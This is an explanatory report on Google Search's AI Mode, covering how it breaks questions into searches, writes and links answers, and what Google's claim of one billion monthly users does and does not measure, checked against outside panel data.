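# Google's AI Mode at One Billion Monthly Users

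## How Google Search moved from links to written answers

AI Mode is the part of Google Search that answers questions in written prose and takes follow-up questions. A model from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, writes the answer and attaches links to web pages. Google opened AI Mode to users across the United States in May 2025. On 19 May 2026, at its yearly developer conference, I/O, Google announced that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users. For most of the 25 years before that, people using Google Search typed a few words, got a ranked list of links, and went to other people's websites to read.

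### The ordinary results page

Google answers a search request, or query, from copies of web pages that it made beforehand. According to Google's guide for site owners, programs called crawlers follow links around the web and download the text, images and videos on the pages they find. Google then analyses this material and stores it in a large database called the index. When a query arrives, software finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops therefore returns different results in Paris than in Hong Kong.

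The core of the results page is the organic results, which are unpaid links. Google says it takes no money to rank a page higher or crawl it more often. Maps, videos and rows of products appear around the organic results. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, notes in its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) that people can use the information in these features without leaving Google's page. Google Search had therefore begun to move away from plain links well before it offered AI-written answers.

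The results page also carries advertisements. Some are text ads, which look much like organic results but are labeled "sponsored", and others show products for sale. Google sells both by auction. A company that makes a sleep-tracking ring, for example, might bid on search terms such as "sleep tracker". When somebody types those words, Google's software gives each competing ad a score, called Ad Rank. According to Google's help pages for advertisers, the score reflects the bid as well as the searcher's location and device, the time of the search, and the other ads and results on the page. The company typically pays only if the searcher clicks on its ad.

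These payments fund the whole service, which is free for searchers. The Competition and Markets Authority reported that more than 200,000 firms in the UK spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in 2024. The regulator also found that Google handles more than 90% of the country's general search queries.

### What websites get for letting Google copy them

Search engines depend on material that other people write. Site owners can tell Google's crawler to skip their pages, and those who let it in do so largely for the visitors. A newspaper can show visitors advertisements or sell them subscriptions, and a shop can sell them goods. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a later order about Google's use of other people's content, refers to "the web traffic needed to monetise content". The order treats anyone who makes content available on the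 web as a publisher, so this exchange of content for visitors involves a plumber with a home page as well as a national newspaper.

The bargain between Google and site owners is loose, because Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, store or show a page, even if the owner follows all of its published rules. Google also controls the layout of the results page, which affects how many visitors a given rank is likely to bring. An owner who dislikes a new layout can withdraw from Search, but Google handles more than 90% of queries, so withdrawing means giving up nearly all the visitors who come from search engines.

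Google makes its money from clicks on ads, and websites get their readers from clicks on organic results. When Google answers a question on its own page, a person may get what they need without clicking on either.

### One question put to three products

Google now offers written answers in three places, which news reports often treat as one. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* (March 2025) gives an example question that helps to distinguish them: how does sleep tracking differ between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat?

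When someone types the question into the ordinary search box, Google may show an AI Overview, a short AI-written summary with links, above the ordinary results. The person can scroll past the summary to reach the organic links and the ads. Google shows an overview only when its systems predict that one would help, so a slightly different wording might not produce one. Google has said in its help pages that users cannot turn AI Overviews off, although they can apply a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

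In AI Mode, which has its own tab, a written answer replaces the list of links. The Gemini model breaks the question into many smaller searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out, and writes one response from the results, accompanied by links. The person can then ask a follow-up question, such as what happens to the heart rate during deep sleep, and AI Mode continues the same conversation. When AI Mode was still a trial, Google said it would show ordinary web results instead whenever confidence in the written answer's quality was too low.

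The Gemini chatbot is separate from Search and has its own app and web address. It too will compare the ring, the watch and the mat, but it may do so without searching the web. Google told the Competition and Markets Authority that the Gemini app draws on Google Search for only a minority of prompts. People also use it to write text and code, make images or control devices at home. In October 2025, the regulator decided which products counted as Google's search service. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode, and nobody objected, including Google. It left out the Gemini app after finding mixed evidence. Some people used the app much like a search engine, but such use was still very small compared with Google Search. The regulator reserved the right to revisit that decision.

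### From AI Overviews to AI Mode, 2023 to 2025

Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2023 as part of its Search Generative Experience, an opt-in experiment, and in March 2024 began showing them to some users who had not opted in, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. The general US launch followed on 14 May 2024. Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid (2024), wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that she expected the summaries to reach more than a billion people by the end of that year. She also assured readers that Google would keep "sending valuable traffic to publishers and creators" and that advertisements would stay in dedicated, clearly labelled slots.

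AI Mode grew out of the way people used these summaries. According to Marini's (2025) company article, *A closer look inside AI Mode*, Google's researchers noticed that some users were trying to trigger them. Users liked the summaries but could not tell when one would appear, and they were already typing longer and more complicated questions. A separate mode would give them a written answer nearly every time. Google released it on 5 March 2025 as a trial for people who paid for its AI subscription.

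Google began rolling out AI Mode in the US on 20 May 2025 as a new tab in Search, with no sign-up required. In *AI in Search*, Reid (2025) called it a glimpse of what was to come and said that many of its features would move into the main search page. On the same day, Google extended AI Overviews to more than 200 countries and territories. In *Google unleashes 'AI Mode' in the next phase of its journey*, an Associated Press report on the launch, Liedtke (2025) wrote that Google's AI makeover of Search was already reducing traffic to websites.

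AI Mode reached the UK in July 2025. On 7 October, Google added more than 35 languages and more than 40 countries and territories, many of them in Europe, bringing the total to over 200 countries and territories (Budaraju, 2025, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*). Google also reported that questions in AI Mode were nearly three times as long as traditional searches.

### The announcement of 19 May 2026

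Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the post that accompanied the 2026 conference, reports that AI Mode "has surpassed one billion monthly users", with queries "more than doubling every ...". It does not give the number of queries. The post dates the milestone to one year after AI Mode's debut, which means the US rollout. Paying subscribers had been using the trial version for two months before that.

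In *I/O 2026*, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) spoke on stage of "monthly active users", a term whose meaning depends on what a company counts as use. He gave separate figures of more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 900 million for the Gemini app, up from 400 million a year earlier. These figures cannot be added to the one for AI Mode, since one person may use all three products. All three figures are Google's own, and news outlets repeated them, sometimes more loosely, as when Cai (2026) put AI Mode at "about 1 billion". Fortune (2026) took the figures for AI Overviews and the Gemini app as a sign of how widely Google can distribute a new AI feature through products people already have. AI Mode had the same advantage because it launched inside Google Search, which already had a large audience.

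Google also redesigned the search box, in what it called the biggest upgrade in over 25 years. The new box grows as people type, suggests ways to phrase a whole question, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. A shortcut to AI Mode sits directly beneath it, as 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) describes. Google began releasing the box that day wherever AI Mode was available, and said people would still get a range of results from it.

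A smaller change, which may matter as much, lets people type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, with the context of the first question carried over. Google began testing this on phones in December 2025 and released it worldwide on phones and computers in May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Someone who starts with an ordinary search can thus end up in AI Mode without choosing its tab.

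Google also said in its post that day that it was expanding Personal Intelligence to nearly 200 countries and territories. This optional feature lets AI Mode draw on a person's Gmail and Google Photos. AI Mode itself had been available in more than 200 countries and territories since the previous October. Google made a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default in AI Mode everywhere, and promised "information agents" for that summer. These programs monitor the web for something a subscriber has asked about, such as a flat that meets a list of requirements, and send a written update when they find it.

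With a list of links, searchers choose a source and judge it on its own page. AI Mode chooses the sources and condenses them, which saves time on a question like the one about sleep trackers. But its fluent answers can contain mistakes, and searchers have to open the sources to check, which the answer makes seem unnecessary.

AI Mode poses a practical problem for advertisers, who have spent two decades bidding on short search terms for a place beside a list of results. Its users ask long questions, and it has no such list. Google announced its first tests of ads in AI Mode in September 2025 and introduced shopping ads in February 2026, according to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026). More ad formats followed in May.

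Websites have the most to lose, because AI Mode relies on their pages but gives readers less reason to visit them. On 3 June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features. The regulator said it would also monitor the changes Google announced on 19 May and bring forward further measures if needed "to ensure a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers".

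## How AI Mode builds an answer

AI Mode searches before it writes an answer. Google has described the stages in documents for website owners and in interviews with its executives. These descriptions are general, and outsiders can see little of the process because it runs on Google's own computers.

Suppose somebody in Chicago asks AI Mode, "Where can six of us have dinner near Union Station on Friday at 7:30? One of us has celiac disease and can't eat gluten, and we want to be able to hear each other." The searches and restaurants below are invented because Google does not publish the searches that AI Mode runs for a given question.

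### Breaking the question into searches

With an ordinary list of links, this person would probably search several times, first for gluten-free restaurants and then for quiet ones, and check the opening hours of each candidate. AI Mode does this work through query fan-out, which means running many related searches at once. Google's guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The person didn't mention chemicals or prevention, so the model also has to predict what else a useful answer should cover.

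For the dinner question, the searches might look like this:

| Part of the question | Possible search | Where an answer might be found |
|---|---|---|
| Celiac disease | Chicago restaurants with a separate gluten-free kitchen | Restaurant websites, reviews by people with celiac disease |
| Near Union Station | restaurants within walking distance of Union Station | Google Maps |
| Six people, Friday at 7:30 | tables for six on Friday evening | Booking services |
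| Able to hear each other | quiet restaurants in the West Loop | Local newspapers, customer reviews |

Google executives have given different figures for how many searches AI Mode runs to answer one question. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, told Fast Company Middle East around the time of the 2025 US launch that the model "has learned to use Google" and generates "potentially dozens of queries" from one question. Nick Fox, the senior vice president in charge of Search, later put the number at tens, hundreds or even thousands, according to Rijo. Both were describing what the system can do, and neither gave an average.

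Nobody outside Google can check these figures. The search consultancy RESONEO built a browser extension that records the data Google sends with its AI answers. RESONEO's *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026) describes 16 recordings, in which the firm found only the query the user had typed. Some questions may not need fan-out. Reid said at the 2025 launch that Search uses Gemini to split up a question when it detects a need for "advanced reasoning".

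Follow-up questions are also difficult because people leave out what they have already said. In Google's example from the Australian launch, someone asks for a walking route around Melbourne's coffee shops and galleries, and then for places to eat "along the way". The second request makes sense only with the first. If the Chicago diner next asks "Which of those has parking?", AI Mode has to carry over the list of restaurants, and probably the time and party size.

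Google may also consider what a person has already read. RESONEO points to a patent granted in June 2024 for a score between 0 and 1 that measures how much a document would add to those a person has already seen. A system could use this score to offer new pages as a conversation goes on, but nobody has confirmed that AI Mode uses it.

### Where the results come from

AI Mode's web searches use the same index as ordinary Search. AI Mode can link to a page only if the page is in that index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. According to Google's guide, the site must also be included in Search's AI features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners.

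AI Mode also uses data from outside ordinary web pages. Stein listed maps, product information, sports scores, weather and stock prices. For shopping questions, it can use the Shopping Graph, Google's product database, which holds more than 60 billion listings, according to Rijo. Shops and restaurants supply some of this information through Google's Merchant Center and Business Profiles. RESONEO found product prices, ratings and review counts in the data behind AI Mode's answers.

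The dinner question needs both kinds of material. A restaurant's Business Profile can give its address and opening hours in a form that software reads easily. Details such as whether the kitchen fries gluten-free food in the same oil as everything else are more likely to appear in a review or on the restaurant's website, if they appear anywhere. Since November 2025, AI Mode in the US has also been able to use services such as OpenTable, Resy and Tock for reservations. According to PPC Land, the diner completes the booking with the partner service.

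The quality of the web results depends on the system that retrieves them, and Google has not said exactly which one AI Mode uses. One candidate is FastSearch, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta, citing Reid's testimony, wrote that it produces short ranked lists of results for a model to base its answer on. It is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality. According to Rijo, experiments by the agency DEJAN in 2025 suggested that AI Mode uses FastSearch. RESONEO cautions that the testimony was about Gemini in general and that Google may reserve better retrieval for its own products.

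Google's guide describes its AI features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". That description could apply whether or not AI Mode uses FastSearch, because FastSearch itself relies on a Google ranking system called RankEmbed. Google trained RankEmbed on people's searches and clicks and on scores from human raters.

### Writing the reply

The Gemini model now has extracts and data to write from. Engineers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) defines grounding as connecting a model's output to retrieved sources, so that the answer is based on documents the system can cite.

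A 2023 patent, *Generative Summaries for Search Results*, describes a process of this kind. The software selects documents from the search results for a query, takes extracts from them, and has a language model combine the extracts into a summary. It can also choose among several models based on the type of query. The patent matches Google's current documentation on the main steps, but it is weaker evidence about AI Mode because companies often patent methods they never use.

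In the dinner example, suppose the searches turn up an Italian restaurant four blocks from the station. Its menu marks gluten-free dishes, a reviewer with celiac disease praises its separate kitchen, and a newspaper calls its back room peaceful. The model might write that the restaurant "would suit your group". None of the three sources says this, and the model has inferred it by combining their facts. Even if a reader follows the links and confirms each fact, the recommendation could be wrong, perhaps because the back room seats only four.

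A chatbot can also answer without searching, as the Gemini app sometimes does, using only the patterns its model learned from an enormous amount of text during training. It may well name some good Chicago restaurants this way, but it has no information about any that opened after its training ended, and it has no retrieved pages to link to.

AI Mode's model also needs what it learned in training, such as the fact that a person with celiac disease should avoid ordinary pasta. But it may also use that training to fill gaps in the search results without the reader noticing. Google appears to have tried to prevent this in Gemini. Dan Petrovic of DEJAN analyzed what RESONEO describes as leaked internal instructions for the model, which include the line "Never use your internal knowledge to answer the user's question." The instructions also require the model to check even facts it learned in training.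 It is not clear whether AI Mode uses the same instructions, and models do not always follow their instructions.

Petrovic's analysis also suggests that Gemini keeps track of its sources by numbering each search and each result, so the label 6.2 would mean the second result of the sixth search. The model can use these labels to tie a statement to a particular page as it writes.

### Choosing the links

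In November 2026 Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners. Schwartz (2026) reproduced the main steps it describes in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The model writes the response using the web results it found, then cites and links to pages that support the information. Google calls this second step corroboration.

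A link in AI Mode therefore marks a page that, in Google's view, supports the text, though the model may have first taken the information from elsewhere. Google's earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, supports this reading. It says that Google's models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, which lets Google show a wider range of links than an ordinary search.

Google then decides which supporting links to show and how to show them. They can appear as small icons within the text, as grouped cards, or in a row that the reader can expand. In the passages Schwartz quotes, Google says it balances relevance and quality against "a clear layout on desktop and mobile" and a diverse set of sources, but it doesn't say how much weight each gets. The owner of the Italian restaurant could not tell from this whether AI Mode left out the restaurant's website because another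 page was better, because it already had enough similar links, or because the screen was full.

Outsiders can instead compare the links in AI answers with those in ordinary results. RESONEO did this for the question "what is a sd card", using the ordinary results, an AI Overview, AI Mode and a fourth, experimental layout. AI Mode cited 11 websites and the ordinary results contained 16, but only five appeared in all four sets. RESONEO reports that in its other recordings, too, many of the sources in AI answers were missing from the ordinary results.

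Query fan-out would produce some of these differences even if Google used its usual rankings when writing AI answers. A blog about eating out with celiac disease might rank first for one of the smaller searches but not appear in the results for the full dinner question, and AI Mode could then cite it because of that one search. Researchers would need to see the smaller searches to tell how much of the difference comes from fan-out and how much from a different way of ranking pages.

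Web Guide, an experimental layout that Google is testing with volunteers in the US, partly shows how much material drops out along the way. It sorts search results into groups with written summaries and displays how many results it analyzed and selected. For the memory card question, Google's page listed 21 results analyzed and 12 selected. RESONEO inferred from gaps in the numbering that the software had begun with 45 candidates. The text cited 14 documents, six of which had no visible card of their own.

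RESONEO found that Web Guide and AI Mode exchange data with Google's computers through the same channel, and concluded that they share a retrieval system. But only a third to a half of the pages AI Mode cited were among those Web Guide had read, so the Web Guide figures roughly indicate what AI Mode may discard.

AI Mode does not show a ranked list of pages, so neither the reader nor a page's owner can tell whether Google considered that page and dropped it. On a ranked list, a page in seventh place is still visible, and its owner can see which pages are above it.

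Google has changed the appearance of its links twice in 2026. In May it announced five changes, including suggestions at the end of an answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) quotes Hema Budaraju, a Google vice president, as saying the company was still improving how it would "show and rank links" in AI answers. In October, Budaraju's *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources.

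### The model behind the answers in late 2026

In November 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode for all users, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. It replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had become the default at the May conference. Google also uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

Subscribers to Google AI Pro or AI Ultra can choose other models from a menu. Google added Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, Gemini 3.8 Flash in September (Southern, *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*, 2026), Gemini 4 Argon in October (Southern, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*, 2026) and Gemini 4 Carbon in early November. The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, arrived on 3 December (Schwartz, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*, 2026). Stein said it would give fast help with difficult, multi-step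 questions.

Google can also choose a model without asking the user. In November 2025 it began sending subscribers' hardest AI Mode questions to Gemini 3 Pro, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). RESONEO found nothing in the data sent to the browser that identifies which model produced a particular answer. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers from different models without knowing it.

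AI Mode is hard to study because its model changes often. A test from June 2026 examined a system with a different default model from the one people were using in December. Google introduced Hydrogen two days after it had begun a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, so website owners whose pages vanished from AI answers that week could not easily tell which change was responsible. Schwartz objected to the timing, arguing that the two updates should not overlap if the AI features are as closely tied to ranking as Google says.

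### Answers that use personal data

Most of the material in an AI Mode answer is publicly available, but Personal Intelligence adds information from the user's own accounts. Google previewed the idea in May 2025. Campus Technology's *Google Reimagines Search with AI Mode* (2025) described how AI Mode might use travel bookings in a person's Gmail to suggest restaurants near their hotel. Personal Intelligence reached paying subscribers in January 2026. It has been free since 19 May, and Google offers it in 98 languages.

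Users choose whether to connect each service, and Google said in May that Calendar would join Gmail and Google Photos. If the Chicago diner had connected Gmail, AI Mode might find a train ticket showing that two of the guests arrive at 7:40, and suggest a later table. The diner would not have to mention the train, but the answer would be harder for anyone else to reproduce or check.

Since February 2026, AI Mode has displayed icons that show when an answer draws on a connected service. PPC Land notes that after a user disconnects a service, related data can remain in Gemini Apps Activity, a record the user has to delete separately.

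### Searches that continue in the background

In an ordinary conversation, AI Mode stops searching once the answer is ready, but an information agent keeps monitoring news sites, blogs, social media posts, and Google's live data on finance, shopping and sport. Users can act directly from its updates.

Google also gave the example of a fan who wants to know when a particular athlete releases a new product with a brand. The Chicago group could ask to be told when a restaurant with a gluten-free kitchen opens near the station. Without an agent, somebody would have to remember to repeat the search every few weeks. But the agent has to judge which changes are worth reporting, and users are unlikely to notice the ones it misses. Google said the agents would come first to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

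### Pages built for one question

Some questions are easier to answer with a diagram or a calculator than with paragraphs. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) introduced what Google calls generative UI (user interface) in November 2025. The model writes the code for a small interactive page that suits the question. Someone who asks how a mechanical watch works might get a working diagram of its parts.

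At its May 2026 conference, Google extended the idea to tools that people can return to, which it calls mini apps. A person planning a wedding or a house move could ask Search to build a tracker for it. A fitness tracker could draw on reviews, live maps and the weather, and change from week to week. Unlike a written answer, these tools can have faults in their code. A planner for the dinner might have every restaurant's details right and still add up the bill incorrectly.

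### What is free and what needs a subscription

Most of AI Mode is free, including the default model. Subscribers mainly get a choice of models and earlier access to new features.

| Feature | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| AI Mode with Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, free |
| Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| Personal Intelligence | Free in nearly 200 countries and territories |
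| Interfaces generated for one question | Free for everyone, under the plan Google announced for summer 2026 |
| Information agents | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers first, under the plan for summer 2026 |
| Mini apps | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US first, under a plan with no fixed date |

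## What "one billion monthly users" counts

A product's monthly active users are the different people or accounts that used it at least once in a month. Somebody who asked AI Mode a single question on 3 May and somebody who asked it twenty questions every day each added one to the total for May. The figure measures reach, which is how many people use a product, but gives very little idea of frequency, which is how often they use it.

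Analysts usually measure how often people use a product by dividing its daily active users by its monthly active users. Two products can both have 100 million monthly users while one has 50 million users on a typical day and the other has 5 million. The average user would then use the first product on half the days of the month and the second on about a day and a half.

Google also has to decide what a user is and what counts as use. A user might be an account, a browser or a phone. Someone who uses AI Mode signed out on a work computer and signed in at home could count as two users. This double counting is possible because Google's help page for AI Mode lists signing in as a condition for using the stronger models, but not for using AI Mode itself.

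Google does not appear to have published the rule it uses to count monthly users. Pichai gave none when he announced the billion in May 2026. The same day, Google's vice president for data science in Search published some US findings in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026), but she specifies only that the billion is a worldwide count.

### The figures Google has given

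| Date | Product | Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | AI Mode | More than 75 million daily users |
| 19 May 2026 | AI Mode | More than 1 billion monthly users |
| 19 May 2026 | AI Overviews | More than 2.5 billion monthly users |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini app | More than 900 million monthly users |
| 22 July 2026 | AI Mode | More than 1 billion monthly users |
| 22 July 2026 | Gemini app | 950 million monthly users |
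| 28 October 2026 | Gemini app | More than 1 billion monthly users |

The daily figure for AI Mode comes from the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It is the only daily figure for AI Mode that Google is known to have released. A May 2026 article by PPC Land (2026) still used it to describe the size of AI Mode's audience in February.

Google reported 75 million daily users in October 2025 and one billion monthly users in May 2026, each time without the other figure. Dividing the first number by the second suggests that the average user came on about two days a month. AI Mode's big international expansion was only three weeks old at the time of the October call, and use kept growing afterwards, so the average for May was probably higher, though nobody outside Google can say by how much.

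If one billion people each used AI Mode on only one day in a 30-day month, it would average about 33 million users a day, the minimum consistent with the monthly total. That is less than half the daily figure Google had already reported in October, so the monthly total alone does not rule out a drop in daily use since then.

Between the two announcements, Google described growth without giving a starting point. In early 2026, Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call* that daily AI Mode queries per user in the US had doubled since launch. That could mean a rise from one question to two or from five to ten. The figure may also cover only the days on which people used AI Mode, in which case someone could ask twice as many questions and still use it only once a month. That spring, in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported "strong growth in both users and usage of AI Mode globally" but gave no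 numbers for either.

In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) again said that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users. It may have had far more by then, since "more than one billion" sets no upper limit. He also updated the figure for the Gemini app from 900 million to 950 million and said that its daily users had tripled in a year, but he gave no daily total for the app either.

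The Gemini app also passed one billion users in October. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Alphabet's earnings release mentions "one billion users", while the accompanying slides specify monthly active users. Only the slides' wording allows a comparison with AI Mode, because "users" could refer to any period. The comparison is still loose, since people usually have to open the Gemini app on purpose, whereas they can enter AI Mode in the middle of an ordinary search.

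### The ways into AI Mode

AI Mode began as a separate tab, and for a while its users were mostly people who had gone looking for it. Google has since added many more entrances:

- People can still go straight to AI Mode at its own web address or through its tab.
- On Google's home page, they can type a question into the search box and tap a button for AI Mode instead of running an ordinary search. Google began testing a button there in June 2025.
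- The Google app has an AI Mode button on its home screen.
- In Chrome, Google's web browser, people can switch to AI Mode from the browser's own search box, according to Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome*. Chrome on iPhones and Android phones also has a button on the page that opens with each new tab. Google introduced that button in the US and planned to bring it to 160 more countries, as described in BGR's *AI Mode Is Now Even Easier To Access On iPhone And Android*.
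- Android users can circle something on their screen, such as a pair of shoes in a video, to search for it. This feature, Circle to Search, has included AI Mode since July 2025. By early 2026 it was available on more than 580 million devices.
- Under an AI Overview, people can type a follow-up question, and the reply comes from AI Mode.

In *Google's AI Box, Siri & Spark, Gemini Trust, Zero Traffic*, Near Media, a firm that analyzes local search, had the sense that the search box Google redesigned in May 2026 would add to this traffic because it would "lead people more often into AI Mode".

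The follow-up box matters most for the user count because it connects AI Overviews to AI Mode. Since its worldwide release in May 2026, readers of an AI Overview have not had to switch to AI Mode deliberately. In July, Pichai described the two as "one seamless Search experience".

The features still have separate names, and AI Mode has its own tab and default model, but the boundary between them has become hard for users to notice. Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search were becoming a single product.

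AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. If two in five of them typed one follow-up a month, AI Mode would have a billion monthly users even if nobody opened its tab. Google has not published how many people arrive by each route, so this is only an illustration. The follow-up box cannot account for all of the first billion, because Google announced that milestone on the same day it said the box was available everywhere, though some users could have come through earlier tests on phones. Any count made since May depends more on the box, and Google could raise the count by making the box larger or moving it up the page.

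### A person who asks one follow-up

Suppose a man searches for how long to boil an egg, and an AI Overview gives him a time. He lives in the mountains, so he types "what about at 2,000 meters?" underneath, reads the reply and closes the page. He does nothing else like this all month, and he has never heard of AI Mode.

Under the usual definition, he is a monthly active user of AI Mode because he asked it a question and it answered. He is also a monthly user of AI Overviews, so he adds one to each total.

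Google also records a move from an AI Overview into AI Mode as both a search and a use of AI Mode. Its help page explains that two entries may appear in the user's search history, one for the original query and another that "reflects the transition to AI Mode for follow-up questions". If the user deletes the conversation from their AI Mode history, it stays in their general Search history until they delete it there too. These records don't show how Google counts its monthly users. It could apply a stricter test, such as a minimum number of questions, but it has not said that it does.

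It is harder to decide whether to count someone who taps the AI Mode button by mistake and leaves without asking anything, or someone who asks a question and gets one of AI Mode's occasional plain sets of links. Both people opened AI Mode but neither received a written answer, so whether they count depends on which of those actions defines a user.

The man with the egg at least wanted an answer, and AI Mode gave him one, so it is fair to say he used it. But he did not choose it over ordinary Search, and his single question does not show that he will return.

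### Measured against all Google searches

Google has not said how often its billion users come back, so outsiders can at best try different rates and compare the resulting usage with the total number of Google searches.

Google rarely updates its total for annual searches. In 2012 it gave a figure equivalent to 1.2 trillion searches a year, and in 2016 it confirmed that the number was at least 2 trillion, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025). The next update came in March 2025, when Google reported more than 5 trillion. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traced that number to internal data from January 2025, before AI Mode existed. A year later, Google's vice president for global ads, Dan Taylor, still put the total at about five trillion at a press briefing reported in Daily Tribune's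 *Google supercharges search and ads* (2026).

Five trillion a year is about 13.7 billion a day. The table below assumes exactly one billion monthly users, a 30-day month and one question per use.

| How often each person uses AI Mode | Average uses a day | Compared with 13.7 billion daily searches |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 33 million | 0.24% |
| Ten times a month | 333 million | 2.4% |
| Every day | 1 billion | 7.3% |

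All three rows describe a product with one billion monthly active users, although the last involves thirty times as much use as the first. Even in the last row, AI Mode would handle only about one question for every fourteen Google searches.

People often ask AI Mode several questions in a row, which would raise these percentages. At three questions per visit, ten visits a month would come to a billion questions a day, the same as in the last row. Total searches have also grown, which lowers the percentages. Pichai said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), so the five trillion figure is probably out of date. Rand Fishkin, who runs the audience research company SparkToro, had already suggested 5.9 trillion in March 2025, which would make ten uses a month 2.1% instead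 of 2.4%.

The result depends much more on how often each user is assumed to use AI Mode than on the exact number of searches. Raising the total from 5 trillion to 5.9 trillion searches changes the result by about a sixth, while raising the assumed use from once a month to ten times a month multiplies it by ten.

### What an outside panel recorded

The main independent evidence comes from Datos, a data company owned by the marketing software firm Semrush. Datos runs a clickstream panel, a sample of people whose web browsing it records, that includes tens of millions of desktop users in the US, the EU and the UK. It publishes the results every quarter with Fishkin, most recently in *State of Search Q2 2026* (2026).

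The percentages up to March come from PPC Land (2026) and those for the second quarter from Search Engine Journal (2026):

| Period | AI Mode's share of US desktop visits | AI Mode's share of EU and UK desktop visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| December 2025 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| February 2026 | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| March 2026 | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.13% | 0.29% |

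The 0.13% figure can be consistent with a billion users because it is a share of everything people visit on a desktop computer, including email, banking and video. Even traditional search engines accounted for only about 10% of desktop activity in the Datos data in the last quarter of 2025, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

Measured against that 10%, AI Mode's 0.13% would amount to about one visit for every 77 to a traditional search engine in the US, or 1.3%. In the EU and UK, the ratio would be about one for every 34, or 2.9%. These ratios are rough, because the 10% comes from an earlier period and Datos may not count a search in quite the same way as a visit to AI Mode. Both are close to the row for ten uses a month in the table of Google searches. That does not prove that people use AI Mode ten times a month, because the panel and the table measure different things, but it does show that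 AI Mode can have a billion monthly users and still receive a very small share of desktop visits.

In the same panel, ChatGPT reached 34.8% of US desktop users in March 2026, but all AI tools together received less than 2% of desktop visits. US Google users averaged 102.5 searches that month. Someone who made about that many ordinary searches and opened AI Mode once would count as a monthly active user, even though AI Mode accounted for about 1% of their searching.

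### What the panel misses

The largest gap is phones, as Fishkin said the data leave out "the two-thirds of searches that happen on mobile". Several ways to open AI Mode, including Circle to Search and the button in the Google app, exist only or mainly on phones. More than one in six AI Mode searches in the US use voice or images, which are easier to use on a phone than at a desk. AI Mode's share could well be higher on phones than on computers, but Datos has no data on this.

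The panel also leaves out most of the world. The US, the EU and the UK together have fewer than 900 million inhabitants, so even if all of them used AI Mode, more than 100 million of the billion users would have to live elsewhere. Many of those could be in India, where AI Mode has been available since June 2025.

If Datos recognizes AI Mode by the web address a person visits, it could also miss conversations that open inside the results page, from the box under an AI Overview. It is not clear how Datos treats these cases. The man with the egg might be included in Google's count but not in the panel's, even if he were using a desktop computer.

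Unrecorded follow-ups could help explain why Datos found no growth in the US in the second quarter, just as Google was opening the follow-up box to everyone. People might have been using AI Mode more but entering it in a way the panel did not record. However, Google made the same change in the EU and the UK, where the measured share rose from 0.21% to 0.29%. Unrecorded follow-ups would have to be much more common in the US to account for the difference.

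The flat US figure was surprising after the previous quarter. In March, when AI Mode had its fastest month of growth in both regions, Fishkin thought its share "could end in double digit percentages". Search Engine Journal said that in the next report US use had reached a plateau, or perhaps fallen. A change from 0.16% to 0.13% is small, and one quarter is too little to establish a decline. But given that change, it is risky to assume that AI Mode queries continued to more than double every quarter over the summer, as Google said in May they had since launch. Pichai did not repeat that claim in his July remarks.

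### How far the headline goes

The safest, narrowest reading of the headline is that, by Google's count, more than a billion users worldwide used AI Mode at least once in a month, however they reached it. The Datos figures do not contradict this. "Users" is more accurate than "people" because one person may be counted more than once.

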